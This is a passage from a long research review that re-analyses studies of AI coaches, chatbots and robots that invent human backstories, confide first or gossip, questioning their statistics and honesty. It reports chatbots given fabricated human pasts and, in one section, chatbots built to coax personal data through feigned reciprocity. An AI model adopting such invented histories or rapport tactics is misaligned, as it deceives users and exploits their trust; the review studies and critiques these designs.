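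A coach's autobiography may not reduce walking, since the evidence that it does comes from one comparison between two groups of 13.

### What a low dishonesty rating can mean

Dishonesty ratings in the trial were low, and they were no higher when the counsellor told the stories as its own. People who cite the trial in defence of invented stories usually rely on these ratings, but the trial was small and may have missed a difference.

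Suppose each participant had given a single rating. The standard approximation for the difference that a trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting, with 13 people in each group and the usual two-tailed threshold of p < .05, is

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 ÷ 13) ≈ 1.10 standard deviations.

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. Adjusting for small samples raises the answer to about 1.15. By convention, a difference of 0.8 already counts as large.

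If people's dishonesty ratings had a standard deviation of one point, a trial of this size would fail to detect a true one-point difference between the groups about three times in ten. For example, the first-person group might average 2.2 and the third-person group 1.2. Their combined average would be 1.7, almost exactly what the researchers observed after the first conversation. The trial would miss a half-point difference most of the time, and even that could matter to a coach whose advice depends on trust.

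Averaging each participant's many ratings over days removes the effect of passing moods, but not lasting differences between suspicious and trusting people. If half the variation in ratings came from such lasting differences, 20 ratings per person would reduce the smallest detectable difference from 1.15 standard deviations to about 0.83, which is still large.

The choice of comparison also made a difference between the groups less likely. Both groups heard something untrue about the counsellor, because a cartoon character can't have a human childhood or a human friend. To find out whether invented stories make a coach seem less honest, researchers would need to compare either version with a coach that told true stories or admitted that its stories were made up.

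Other features of the trial may have kept the ratings low. People rated the counsellor only after completing a conversation, so anyone who felt cheated and stayed away that day gave no rating. They also answered the questions on the same computer that ran the counsellor, which may have made them more polite, as in the experiments by Reeves and Nass.

A larger trial would solve the problem of sample size but not the more basic problem that a low dishonesty rating can reflect either harmless make-believe or successful deception. A listener who knows that the counsellor's stories are invented and enjoys them as she would a radio serial might rate the counsellor "not at all" dishonest, and so might a listener who believes that the stories happened.

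The researchers conclude that users are willing to accept a fictional story that would be plausible if the character were human. They may well be right, since few adults think that an animated figure had a childhood, and the participants were mostly well educated and used to computers. But a participant could have supposed that the stories came from the life of a real exercise counsellor on whom the developers had based the character. That would have been a reasonable guess, since Bickmore's thesis names two trainers who served as role models for Laura. The three daily questions couldn't reveal such a belief. A further question, such as "Did these things happen to anyone?", would have distinguished participants who believed this from those who took the stories as fiction.

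Aylett et al. (2023), in *Embodied conversational agents*, conclude from the Northeastern work that the extent of the deception is unclear, that users may not be upset by it, and that the design succeeds in its aim. They contrast this with a talk at a 2022 robotics conference, where a speaker named Fisk warned against promoting robots as companions or substitute carers capable of "meaningful" interactions. The trial gives some evidence about whether users are upset, but Fisk's warning concerns what users are led to believe, and people can hold a false belief without being upset by it. Whether the falsehood wrongs them is a moral question, which user ratings cannot settle.

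### A robot from another planet

One way to reduce the risk of deception is to give the coach a past that nobody would believe. Swift-Spong, Wen and colleagues (2016) tried this with a Nao, a small humanoid robot, in *Comparing backstories of a Socially Assistive Robot exercise buddy for adolescent youth*. In one version the robot was a traveller from another planet, and in the other it was simply a robot. It revealed its backstory gradually during the interaction. According to Nasihati Gilani and colleagues, the two versions did not differ in how participants rated the robot or in how active participants were.

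Nasihati Gilani and colleagues interpret the lack of detectable differences between the two backstories as a sign that a story's realism may not be so critical, or that the novelty of an unusual story makes up for its lack of realism. The second interpretation implies that novelty and lack of realism may have had opposite effects that cancelled out, but a single comparison can't show whether they did. Failing to detect a difference also doesn't establish that the two backstories work equally well.

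Neither of the robot's identities was human, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the robot described a marriage or a knee operation. The plain robot told no far-fetched stories about itself and had no measurable disadvantage. If larger trials found the same, designers would need some other benefit to justify an invented past.

### Newer coaches with invented experience

No direct replication of the 2009 trial appears to have been published by late 2026. The closest successor compares a chatbot that has an invented past with one that has none. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Collective Voice*, built RecoveryTeller, an LLM chatbot that presents itself as a mentor who has fully recovered from an eating disorder. When a user mentions a difficulty related to the disorder, RecoveryTeller tells a short first-person story about its own recovery, then makes a suggestion based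 on it.

People who have recovered from eating disorders can be valuable mentors, but few are available, and some find that their own symptoms increase when they take on the role. A chatbot can't relapse, so Choi and colleagues wanted to find out whether one with an invented life story could provide the same kind of support without putting anyone at risk.

Twenty-six people with eating disorders used two chatbots, RecoveryTeller and WellnessBot, for ten days each, with a break of at least four days in between. WellnessBot ran on the same underlying system and gave similar guidance, but its persona was a lay mentor with no history of illness. Participants felt more emotional support from RecoveryTeller and a stronger bond with it, but this did not automatically make them more confident in its guidance. They found advice credible when it was specific, well grounded and practical, not just when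 they felt understood. Many saw the two chatbots as complementary and preferred one or the other depending on the situation.

This result is more informative about trust than a single rating of dishonesty, because it separates warmth from belief in the advice. It is a weaker test of the stories, because the agents' instructions differed in other ways. RecoveryTeller was also told to keep its remarks short and natural and to maintain a mentor's boundaries in unrelated chat, whereas WellnessBot was told to chat about other subjects like a friend. Some of the difference in warmth could come from these instructions. The findings draw on survey answers, chat logs and interviews, so they describe how the support felt over ten days rather than whether anyone's illness improved.

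Part of a human mentor's value is that their own recovery proves people can get better. A vignette from RecoveryTeller may contain sensible advice and may comfort the reader, but it can't be evidence that recovery is possible, since nobody recovered. A reader who took hope from it as evidence would be making a mistake, even if the hope turned out to be justified.

A virtual exercise partner can also invent a record of its own physical activity. In *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual*, Silacci, Cherubini and colleagues (2026) recruited 280 students in Lausanne and randomly assigned them to exercise alone, with another student, or with one of two versions of Alex, an agent based on GPT-4o. One version looked like a person in a hoodie with an "AI" logo, and the other looked like a cyborg. The researchers told participants from the outset that Alex was an AI. For three months, Alex chatted with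 its partner and displayed progress towards a daily goal of 10,000 steps, as though it were walking too.

The language model generated Alex's step counts. Each hour, the program gave the model the participant's steps for the previous hour and their total for the same day of the previous week, and asked for a number that would set a healthy challenge without being discouraging. Alex's steps were therefore always an adjustment of the participant's, whereas a human partner's would reflect that partner's own day.

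Participants reported a much stronger bond with Alex than with a fellow student. On a scale from 1 to 7, bond scores were around 4.0 to 4.5 for Alex and 2.5 to 2.7 for human partners. The comparison favored Alex because some human pairs never exchanged a message, while Alex got in touch at one o'clock whenever a day had passed without contact. Human partners nevertheless gave people a stronger sense that somebody was there.

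Despite the bond, neither version of Alex led to significantly more steps than exercising alone, during the three months or in the three months afterwards. Relative to each group's starting level, the change in steps was less favourable with either version of Alex than with no partner (p < .001). This resembles the Northeastern results, but it calls for caution, partly because only 128 people supplied step data for the full six months. As Silacci and colleagues describe it, their model also accounted for differences in how much people usually walked, but not for differences in how their walking changed over the months, which would make the p-values too small. Both versions of Alex also had invented step counts, so the trial can't show what the invention contributed.

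Silacci and colleagues' interviews with 30 participants provide some evidence of what users believed, which the 2009 trial lacked. The participants were not concerned about deception and rarely confused Alex with a human. One called the steps "arbitrary numbers" because no person was walking. Another nevertheless treated Alex's progress as a target to beat, and went for a walk after falling below it. A third had trouble competing with something that doesn't literally walk or run and felt that "deep down there's nothing behind it", but thought that a daily report of Alex's steps might still have made them feel somewhat competitive.

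## Laboratory experiments on swapping stories and confidences

The Northeastern counsellor told stories but never asked for one back. In conversation, people tell almost a quarter of their stories in response to one that somebody else has just told, according to a count that Nasihati Gilani and colleagues cite. Researchers can examine these exchanges more closely in the laboratory than during a month of coaching, because they control what the agent says and record the person's reply. However, most laboratory conversations last less than an hour, and the participants have little at stake.

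### Arnold and Arron

Nasihati Gilani and colleagues built two male characters of similar age and appearance. One, Arnold, told stories about himself, and the other, Arron, told stories about an acquaintance. The researchers recruited 60 people through Craigslist. Each participant asked each character ten ice-breaker questions and answered when the character returned the question.

The pair came in three versions: videos of real people telling stories of human life, animated figures telling the same stories, and animated figures that described themselves as computer characters. Twenty participants met each version, and half of them started with Arnold. In the third version, when a participant asked what Arron and his friends liked to do, Arron replied that the virtual humans were too busy talking to people to go out together. He then described a researcher's backpacking trip in the Tetons.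 The participant responded by talking about old Nintendo games, camping and a barbecue.

| Rating, from 1 to 5 | Arnold (own stories) | Arron (acquaintance's stories) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapport, main scale | 3.61 | 3.42 | .08 |
| Rapport, additional questions | 3.41 | 3.10 | .04 |
| How much the participant had shared | 3.92 | 3.65 | .01 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.55 | .02 |
| Cheerful | 3.94 | 3.64 | .04 |
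| Aloof | 2.56 | 2.84 | .02 |

On the main rapport scale, Arnold scored higher only when the characters had a human backstory (p = .03 for the interaction). For a designer, this suggests that a machine gains nothing by talking about itself as a machine. But the additional rapport questions showed no such significant pattern, and only 20 people met the machine version.

The trustworthiness result is weaker than its p-value suggests. Trustworthiness was one of 30 personality traits that the researchers included for exploratory purposes. For each trait, they tested the effects of whose stories the character told, which version it was and which character came first, along with every combination of the three, which makes seven tests per trait and 210 in all. If nothing had any effect, about ten or eleven of these tests would be expected to reach p < .05 by chance. The researchers report five.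 This comparison is only a rough guide because ratings of different traits tend to be correlated, but the trustworthiness result would need to be tested in a larger experiment of its own before anyone relied on it.

Arnold always told the first-person stories, so a more pleasant voice or better anecdotes could also explain his advantage. The 2009 trial avoided this problem by using the same counsellor and nearly the same wording for both groups.

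Participants said they had shared more with Arnold, but they didn't talk to him for longer and were no more likely to answer him with a story. They talked longest to whichever character they met second, perhaps because they were getting used to the exercise. The researchers measured the length of the answers and counted stories but didn't rate intimacy, so participants may have given Arnold more intimate answers of the same length, or they may have judged their own answers more personal after hearing personal stories.

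Participants did not give detectably lower trust ratings to an animated character with a false college past than to one that admitted to being software. This is some evidence against the principle that stories must be real. But each participant met only one kind of character, so those who heard the false past could not compare that character with an openly artificial one.

### Thirty-six questions

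In 1997, the psychologist Arthur Aron and colleagues published a procedure called Fast Friends for making two strangers feel close within a single meeting. The strangers take turns answering 36 questions that become steadily more personal.

In *Fast Friends*, Schneeberger, Reinwarth and colleagues (2023) had 72 students, 70 of them in psychology, go through the questions with Gloria, an animated woman on a television screen. A hidden experimenter triggered her lines. The researchers wrote Gloria's answers to gradually give her a consistent human past, like that of a student in her twenties. One question is whose death in the family would be most disturbing, which a character can't answer directly without inventing a family.

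The students rated their closeness to Gloria by choosing one of seven pictures of two circles that overlap to different degrees. Their average rose from 2.56 after 12 questions to 2.93 after 24 and 3.39 after 36. Every student had the same conversation, so the rise could be due to Gloria's past, to the questions, or to spending more time with her. Closeness rose faster among students who trusted Gloria more, and Schneeberger and colleagues conclude that trust is a prerequisite for closeness. But they measured trust only at the end, when feeling close might already have made students more trusting.

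*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment that compared invented confidences with real ones. The researchers recruited 492 students in Germany for a text version of Fast Friends. Participants answered eight questions about either small-talk topics, such as their favourite season, or deep-talk topics, such as their most valuable memory. After each answer, they read their partner's answer to the same question.

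The partner's answers were all prepared in advance, so participants never had a live partner. For the AI answers, the researchers prompted PaLM 2, a Google language model, in a single session in February 2024 to invent biographies of six typical students aged 25 and answer all the questions from their perspective. The human answers came from six real students, selected at random from 20 who had written theirs in a laboratory. Every partner's introduction gave a name, age, city and degree subject that PaLM 2 had made up, so even the human partners had a partly invented identity.

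To make the exchange seem live, the researchers had participants spend 50 seconds in a virtual waiting room and later wait a few seconds for some of the replies. They excluded the six people who doubted the story.

Participants rated closeness on a similar set of nine pictures. The averages in the last row of the table below are approximate because they are calculated from the combined averages that Kleinert and colleagues report.

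| Conversation | Answers written by people | Answers written by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Small talk, partner labelled human | 4.33 | 3.82 |
| Deep talk, partner labelled human | 3.85 | 4.48 |
| Deep talk, partner labelled AI | about 3.7 | about 3.7 |

In deep talk with a supposed human, the model's answers produced more closeness than real students' answers (p = .028). The gap was 0.63 points, or about 0.36 standard deviations, and the source of the answers accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in closeness. In small talk, the students' answers produced more closeness, but the difference was not significant (p = .091). This contrast between deep and small talk was significant (p = .005).

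The model's advantage in deep talk came partly from the poor performance of the human answers. The personal questions in Fast Friends are supposed to bring people closer, but participants who read human answers felt no closer after deep talk than after small talk, and their average closeness was lower after deep talk. The laboratory students were told to answer each question within about 90 seconds. They also knew that the stranger who would read their answers was in the same room, which is a good reason to be guarded.

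### More disclosure, or more words about feelings

Kleinert and colleagues attribute the model's success to greater self-disclosure, which they measured with software that counts words about the self, emotions and social life as a share of all words. The model's six sets of deep-talk answers averaged 38.0, compared with 32.3 for the human sets (p = .002). Participants felt closer to partners with higher scores (correlation 0.24), and they scored slightly higher themselves when they read the model's answers (34.8 against 33.3, p = .049).

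Kleinert and colleagues published all the answers, translated from German, and they suggest a somewhat different explanation. When asked about the last time they had cried, all six invented students described one occasion in company and one alone. The invented Anna, for instance, had cried while telling her mother about a breakup. The real student behind the other Anna wrote that she generally doesn't cry in front of people, and that the last time was six or seven months ago. Another real student couldn't remember crying in front of anyone, but had cried alone when his rabbit had to be put down.

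Real students often revealed more than the model's characters when asked about valuable memories. Thomas, an invented character, had climbed Mount Kilimanjaro, felt proud and learned that he could achieve anything. His human counterpart remembered visiting his dying grandfather, who was already very weak but clearly reacted when the family arrived. The software scores sentences by their vocabulary, so its scores don't reflect that the second memory is more intimate. The model's answers were also more complete and more openly emotional, and either quality might have made its characters seem warmer.

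With only 12 sets of answers, the data can't separate these explanations. The sets differ in many ways besides their scores, and the high-scoring ones might all share some other quality that readers liked. The participants' own disclosure wasn't significantly related to how close they felt, which doesn't fit well with the theory that people grow close by exchanging confidences.

### The effect of an AI label

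In the second part of the research, Kleinert and colleagues told another 170 students that they would be talking to an AI. These students answered the deep-talk questions and read the same answers as before, about half of them written by people. The researchers compared them with the students from the first part who had answered the same questions but believed their partner was human.

The AI label lowered average closeness from 4.17 to 3.72 (p = .028), a difference of about 0.24 standard deviations, and accounted for 1.5 per cent of the variation. Closeness still grew over the conversation, by about one point among students who knew an AI had written the answers and by 1.3 points among those who thought a person had written the same answers.

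Students who expected an AI still felt closer to it after reading that it was 25, lived in a shared flat in Freiburg and had recently been through a breakup. This effect may have come from the conversation rather than the invented life. The experiment had no AI that spoke as an AI, so it can't show whether honest answers would have worked as well.

The label also made people write less, an average of 182 words compared with 198 (p = .022), and those who wrote less felt less close. The researchers suggest that people put less effort into a conversation with a machine. But people may also have written less because they felt less close.

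The paper's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", but the word "only" is stronger than the evidence. Although the model's average advantage nearly disappears under the AI label, the test of whether the label changed that advantage was not significant (p = .155).

The experiment can't show whether the confidences affected trust. The researchers had planned to measure it with a game in which participants could entrust money to their partner, but 47 per cent of them handed over the maximum, which left too little variation to analyse. The results may also not apply to today's chatbots, because PaLM 2 is an old model and wrote its answers before the participants had said anything. A current chatbot playing the invented Anna would ask participants about their own breakups, which might make them feel closer to it or give it more chances to say something unconvincing.

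### Chatbots that confide first

Other experiments use the agent's disclosures to get the user to talk. An influential one gave 47 university students in Japan a chatbot to talk to every day for three weeks. *I Hear You, I Feel You* (Lee, Yamashita and colleagues, 2020) first reported it, and *Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change* (Lee, 2021) gives a fuller account.

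The chatbot asked all the students about their mood and day. Every other day it also asked two sensitive questions, such as whether they had suffered abuse or how they would prefer to die. Between the questions about their day and the sensitive ones, one group had small talk in which the chatbot disclosed deep thoughts and feelings, and a second had small talk with more superficial disclosures. A third group had no small talk. The chatbot disclosed nothing while asking the sensitive questions, so any effect of its disclosures on the answers had to carry over from the small talk.

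Both groups that had small talk revealed more about their feelings when answering the sensitive questions than the third group (p < .05). They also trusted the chatbot more. After three weeks, average trust on a scale from 1 to 7 was 6.3 with deep disclosures, 6.0 with superficial ones and 5.3 with none. Intimacy rose significantly only in the group that heard deep disclosures, from 4.93 after the first week to 5.87 after the third.

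The comparison with the third group mixes the effect of disclosure with the effect of having any small talk. One student in that group said that using the chatbot was like answering a survey every day. The comparison between deep and superficial disclosures is cleaner, but it gives less support to the idea that depth matters. Students who heard deep disclosures wrote longer answers to the sensitive questions (p < .01), but they did not reveal significantly more about their feelings. Even the difference in length is uncertain, because the analysis, as Lee describes it, allowed for differences between questions but not between people. A few talkative students could therefore have made one group look more forthcoming.

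Some students who heard the deep disclosures said they opened up because they felt they owed the chatbot a serious answer after it had shared its own experience, an example of reciprocity in social penetration theory. Students in all three groups also said they could speak freely because the chatbot wasn't a person and they didn't have to worry about its reaction. Giving a chatbot a more humanlike past might make people feel more obliged to reciprocate but less free to speak.

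The researchers had also told the students that the chatbot was based on a human counsellor's background and experience. Lee took this idea from the 2009 trial. The students therefore had some reason, which users of most companion chatbots don't have, to think that the disclosures came from a real person's life.

The more recent *Self-Disclosing Chatbot* (Park, Park and Seo, 2025) compares two chatbots that asked students the same questions about academic stress. They differed only in that one shared worries of its own before asking. Stress scores from conversations with that chatbot agreed more closely with a standard questionnaire (0.94 against 0.86 for agreement within one point). Students who used it also named the sources of their stress more concretely and made more practical plans for coping, which is more useful for a health coach than a rating of closeness.

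LLMs can also tailor the confidences to the listener. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested a system based on GPT-4o that first asks users what is worrying them about work. It then invents five people who have been through something similar, and the user picks one to talk to. A student worried about getting into AI research might be offered a 26-year-old computer science graduate who struggled to enter the same field.

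The researchers randomly assigned 210 people to this system with its tailored past, to a chatbot with no persona, or to one that made brief general disclosures such as "I've felt that too", and analysed data from 170 of them. Rapport was lowest without a persona, higher with general disclosures, and highest with the tailored past. The gains were clearest in how personally relevant users found the conversation.

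This is some of the most direct evidence that a detailed invented past does more than a vague claim of sympathy, and it comes from live conversations. However, the groups also differed in that only users of the tailored system chose their partner, and people may warm to someone they have picked. Choosing from five made-to-order pasts also makes it fairly obvious that they are invented, which is not obvious when a backstory emerges in conversation. The questionnaire covered rapport and enjoyment but not honesty.

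Confiding first doesn't always work. *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026) reports an experiment in which people did tasks with a robot. Participants disclosed more when the robot directly prompted them, but did not become more engaged in the rest of the interaction. One participant wanted the robot to share more first and felt it was "trying to trick me into talking". Another was more curious about the robot and its attributes than about its supposed experiences.

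### Rapport as a way to collect personal data

People are sometimes right to suspect a trick. Bastian Schiller, who worked on the closeness experiments, warns in Heidelberg University's *When Artificial Intelligence Creates Stronger Emotional Closeness than a Human* that people could use AI to deliberately manipulate emotional closeness.

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to ordinary chatbots or to chatbots built to gather personal information. One kind of information-gathering chatbot asked for it openly, and another gave useful help before asking. A third, "reciprocal" kind also offered sympathy and reassurance, and told short stories about other people's experiences. The researchers ran all the chatbots on their university's computers and revealed the purpose afterwards,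 when participants could withdraw their data.

The reciprocal chatbots collected significantly more personal information than the ordinary ones, though less than the two blunter kinds. But participants saw them as less of a privacy risk than the blunter chatbots and trusted them about as much as the ordinary ones. Participants also lied less to the reciprocal chatbots than to the blunter ones. Of the 40 people who the researchers could confirm had given false details, 33 had been talking to one of the blunter kinds, four to a reciprocal chatbot and three to an ordinary one.

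With about 125 people for each kind of chatbot, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference in trust of roughly 0.35 standard deviations, much smaller than the 2009 trial could have detected. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that people can trust a chatbot built to work against them about as much as a harmless one.

The reciprocal chatbots combined the stories with several other friendly behaviours, so the experiment does not show that the stories were responsible. They may even have been the weakest part, since a few participants found the relatable examples "inauthentic" or "unnecessary", but nobody complained about the supportive tone. Zhan and colleagues suggest that a more sophisticated chatbot could drop the stories for users who dislike them and keep the support.

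A health coach needs some of the same information, including age, medical conditions and worries about money. Whether getting users to disclose it is good for them depends on what happens to the information afterwards, and they can't judge that from how pleasant the conversation is.

### From a student's session to a patient's coach

The people in these experiments differ from patients in ways that could change the results. Kleinert and colleagues excluded anyone with mental health problems or in psychiatric, neurological or psychotherapeutic treatment, and Lee excluded students with high levels of distress. These exclusions were ethically justified, but they removed many of the people to whom a coach's confidences might matter most. Someone who is lonely or frightened could respond more strongly to a story of shared illness, and could also be hurt more on learning that the story was invented.

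A patient also has more to lose by being candid. A man with diabetes who admits to skipping his insulin may expect a lecture from his doctor or a note in his medical record, while a student who tells a researcher's chatbot about crying over an exam faces no obvious consequences. Lee's research came closest to the patient's situation in a fourth week, when the chatbot introduced a mental health professional and asked the students to review their earlier answers and share them with that person. On average, students in each group went on disclosing to the chatbot as deeply as before. But they were healthy volunteers who had never met the professional, and no treatment depended on what they said.

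The length of an experiment matters too, though it isn't clear whether longer exposure helps or hurts. In Lee's study, the groups answered the sensitive questions in similar depth during the first week and began to diverge only after about nine days, so a single session could miss a benefit that takes time to develop. It could also miss boredom, since listeners in the 2009 trial enjoyed the counsellor's stories less as the weeks went by. One participant in the 2026 robot experiment noticed that the robot seemed to run out of details when asked for more.

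Single-session experiments are most informative about a first appointment. A coach taking a medical history has perhaps half an hour to get a stranger to describe what they eat, how much they drink and which tablets they have stopped taking. The experiments make it plausible that a coach would get fuller answers if it disclosed something about itself. They don't show that it needs to invent a human past, because none of the experiments on getting people to talk about themselves compared an invented human confidence with a true statement about the program.

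These experiments also show little about what happens when the user finds out. Kleinert and colleagues emailed their participants two weeks after data collection ended to explain who or what had really written the answers, but they did not measure closeness again.

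## Experiments with robots and chatbots that gossip

People grow closer by sharing opinions of others as well as by confiding in each other, and some researchers have tried making machines gossip too. Under the principle "don't gossip", machines should avoid this because a story about a third person can be too personal. Only a few experiments bear on this disagreement, and there appears to be no published trial of a health coach that gossips.

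### What counts as gossip

In *AI Gossip*, the philosophers Krueger and Osler (2025) define gossip as a relation between a speaker, a hearer and an absent subject, so people cannot gossip about themselves or the person they are talking to. The information must also be "juicy", meaning it isn't common knowledge and carries a judgement, usually that the subject has broken some norm, though praise can count too. Mentioning that Devika has a cold is not gossip, but saying that Carmen is a nightmare to work with is. By this definition, an agent's stories about its own life are never gossip, and the exercise counsellor's stories about a friend would be gossip only if they included a judgement of the friend.

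Gossip feels intimate because the speaker seems to have singled out the hearer to share something others don't know. Telling it implies trust, and a hearer who agrees with the judgement sides with the speaker. The speaker usually also takes a risk, since the gossip could get back to the person being discussed.

A machine can meet the outward parts of the definition by giving a user an unflattering opinion of somebody else, although a text chatbot can't tell whether that person is present. Krueger and Osler's main example is Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter who wrote in 2023 about an unsettling conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. Friends and readers later sent Roose hostile answers that other chatbots had given to questions about him. Meta's Llama 3 produced several paragraphs on his failings, ending with "I hate Kevin Roose". Roose is an imperfect example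 because he is a well-known journalist, and Krueger and Osler's definition excludes gossip about celebrities.

A machine has no wish to be close to the hearer and nothing to lose if the remark gets out. Krueger and Osler point out that companies design chatbots to feel personal, with a friendly tone, a memory of earlier conversations and answers that vary from user to user. This is their reply to the objection that a chatbot singles nobody out because it would give the same opinion to anyone who asked. The design explains why a user might feel singled out, but the chatbot still hasn't confided in them. According to *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (Hua, Lin and Hsieh, 2026), which compares public forums for agents and for people, it is unresolved whether gossip creates bonds among AI agents themselves.

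### One remark about the experimenter

The most direct test of gossip with human listeners comes from Yale University. *The Effects of a Gossiping Robot on Team Cohesion* (Limprayoon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 38 people helped a Nao robot practise Set, a game of finding three cards that fit together under certain rules. Over ten rounds the robot made small talk, some of it about its life as a robot. For instance, it said that it wanted to meet the Mars rovers and that it had a tall brother called Romeo, also a robot.

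In the ninth round, the robot talked about the experimenter. It told half of the participants that she brought snacks for her labmates and was "so kind", and the other half that she talked behind her labmates' backs and was "so mean".

Participants filled in questionnaires before and after the game. The researchers analysed data from 34 people, 17 in each group, after excluding sessions with technical problems and one in which the participant spent more than 40 minutes on the tutorial. Because they made three comparisons for each measure, they counted a result as significant only if p was below .0167.

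| Measure | Praise: before and after | Criticism: before and after | p for the difference between the two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness (1 to 7) | 1.76 to 2.59 (p = .006) | 2.06 to 2.59 (p = .06) | .4 |
| Belonging (1 to 5) | 2.78 to 3.16 (p = .0099) | 3.08 to 3.18 (p = .6) | .2 |
| Performance trust (0 to 5) | 3.21 to 3.85 (p = .011) | 3.30 to 3.38 (p = .6) | .1 |
| Moral trust (0 to 5) | 3.00 to 3.22 (p = .3) | 3.61 to 2.92 (p = .014) | .0099 |

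Closeness, belonging and performance trust rose significantly only among people who heard praise, and Limprayoon and colleagues conclude that positive gossip can help a person and a robot work as a team. But each test compared a group's change with zero, not with the other group's change, so these results don't show that the groups differed.

The closeness scores show why this matters. Closeness rose by 0.83 points with praise and by 0.53 with criticism, and both groups finished at 2.59. The reported test statistics imply that each rise has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of about 0.26 points. The difference between the rises, measured in its own standard errors, is therefore

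(0.83 − 0.53) ÷ √(0.26² + 0.26²) ≈ 0.8.

It would have to be about 2 to reach even the usual threshold of p < .05. Two groups with the same underlying rise could easily produce these results, with one just reaching statistical significance and the other just missing it.

The experiment also lacked a gossip-free control group. Participants gave their first ratings before the game, so ten rounds of play and chat could have produced the whole rise in closeness, regardless of what the robot said about the experimenter.

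Moral trust was the only measure whose change differed significantly between the two groups. It rose by 0.22 points with praise and fell by 0.69 with criticism, a gap of 0.91. However, 0.61 of that gap comes from a difference that existed before the robot gossiped, when the criticism group already trusted it more (3.61 against 3.00). After the game the groups were 0.30 points apart, which is less than the standard error of that difference (about 0.38).

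A group that starts high by chance will tend to score lower the next time, and a group that starts low will tend to score higher. This probably explains some of the result but not all of it, because chance alone should only bring the criticism group back towards the joint starting average of about 3.3, and its score fell to 2.92. Limprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that the starting differences could have influenced their results. The experiment gives some reason to think that a robot loses moral trust by criticizing someone, but a larger experiment could easily overturn this finding.

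The remark did not detectably change whether people accepted the robot's choice of cards. In the fifth and tenth rounds, QR codes hid everything on the cards except their colours, and the robot told participants they would have to trust it. In the praise group, 15 of the 17 participants said they trusted its choice before the gossip and 16 did afterwards. In the criticism group, the number was 15 both times. Since almost everyone accepted the robot's choice from the start and nobody risked anything by doing so, this measure could have revealed only a large fall in trust.

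A person could also reasonably think a robot spiteful and still believe it can read a QR code. Users need to trust both a health coach's competence and its character, but for different things. A user who doubts the coach's character might follow its advice on stretching but not tell it how much they drink.

### Shared dislikes and harmless news

In a later Japanese experiment, *Does Sharing Negative Opinions About Others Foster Human-Robot Closeness?*, Mitsuno, Ban and Yoshikawa (2025) built a robot that told users its negative opinions of other people. They expected this to bring users closer to the robot, as shared dislikes can between people, but it had no significant effect. They suggest that people find such remarks less ethically acceptable from a robot than from a person. The fall in moral trust at Yale is consistent with this, but testing it properly would require a person and a robot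 to make the same remarks.

Milder talk about absent parties has had better results, though little of it is gossip in Krueger and Osler's sense. In *Robot-on-Robot Gossiping to Improve Sense of Human-Robot Conversation* (Mitsuno, Yoshikawa and Ishiguro, 2020), the absent party was another robot. The researchers wanted to avoid exposing private information, which earlier robots could do by repeating one user's remarks to the next.

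Twenty-five students talked about food with two versions of a childlike robot about 30 centimetres tall. When a student liked cake and the robot didn't, one version told the student not to worry. The other version said this too, but added that a different robot had mentioned liking cake too. Students rated the gossiping version higher for agency, meaning its capacity for memory, morality and self-control (3.41 against 2.96, p = .0079). Their ratings of how much they wanted to talk to each version again did not differ significantly. But when they had to choose which version they would rather talk to again, 19 of the 25 (inferred from the test statistic) chose the gossiping one.

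The gossiping version also said more, and Mitsuno and colleagues accept that this could explain its advantage. Its extra sentence told students that someone shared their taste, which might be pleasant to hear no matter who it was. The absent robot's fondness for cake was also invented, like the childhood a virtual coach describes.

Other experiments have used true information about real people. *Evaluation of a Daily Interactive Chatbot That Exchanges Information about Others* (Mitsuno, Yoshikawa and colleagues, 2022) tested a chatbot for 14 days with 120 participants in groups of friends. Passing on information about absent friends seemed to keep people motivated to talk to the chatbot and to make it feel less mechanical.

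The closest study to a health setting is *Dialogue Agents that Share Family Information to Strengthen Grandparent–Grandchild Relationships* (Mitsuno, Ban and colleagues, 2026), which involved 52 grandparent–grandchild pairs. A chatbot messaged both members of each pair about five times a day for ten days, asking about sleep, meals and plans. For half of the pairs, it also passed on what it had learned, for example that a grandchild had been at home the other day too. It told neither person anything unkind, and both knew it might share parts of their conversations.

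Grandparents who got this news needed fewer reminders to reply (a median of none, compared with one, p = .013). Neither they nor the grandchildren rated their wish to use the chatbot significantly higher. Ratings of closeness between grandparent and grandchild didn't differ significantly either, but written answers did. Fourteen of the 26 grandparents who got news described a better connection, compared with four of the 26 who didn't, and the grandchildren's answers showed a similar gap. The grandparents' ratings are less reliable because 23 of the 52 failed an attention check and the researchers excluded their ratings.

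Anxiety fell over the ten days in both groups, and sharing news made no significant difference to anxiety or depression. Both groups used a chatbot, so the study can't show whether the chatbot caused the fall. The study also looked at harmless family news shared between people who already love each other, which is very different from a coach criticising a stranger.

### Harm to the person talked about

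Much harmless news is dull, which is a drawback for designers. In the Japanese paper *対話システムが共有する第三者情報に対するユーザの興味度推定モデルの構築*, Kanayama, Mitsuno and colleagues (2025) tried to help chatbots choose more interesting material. They collected 1,399 short statements about an imaginary acquaintance and had people rate how interesting each one was from 1 to 7. Training GPT-4o to predict these ratings cut its average error from 0.72 points to 0.39.

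| Statement about the acquaintance | How interesting | How private |
|---|---|---|
| Cut their toenails | 1.50 | 3.31 |
| Drank coffee | 2.60 | 1.81 |
| Won the top prize at a painting exhibition | 5.42 | 2.92 |
| Killed someone | 6.02 | 6.77 |
| Won 100 million yen in a lottery | 6.53 | 6.66 |

The two most interesting facts in these examples are also the two most private. The painting prize is interesting without being very private, so a chatbot could look for news of that kind. But if its designers optimised it only to hold the user's attention, it would not favour the prize over the killing. A health coach that talks to many people would have plenty of private material, such as relapses and test results.

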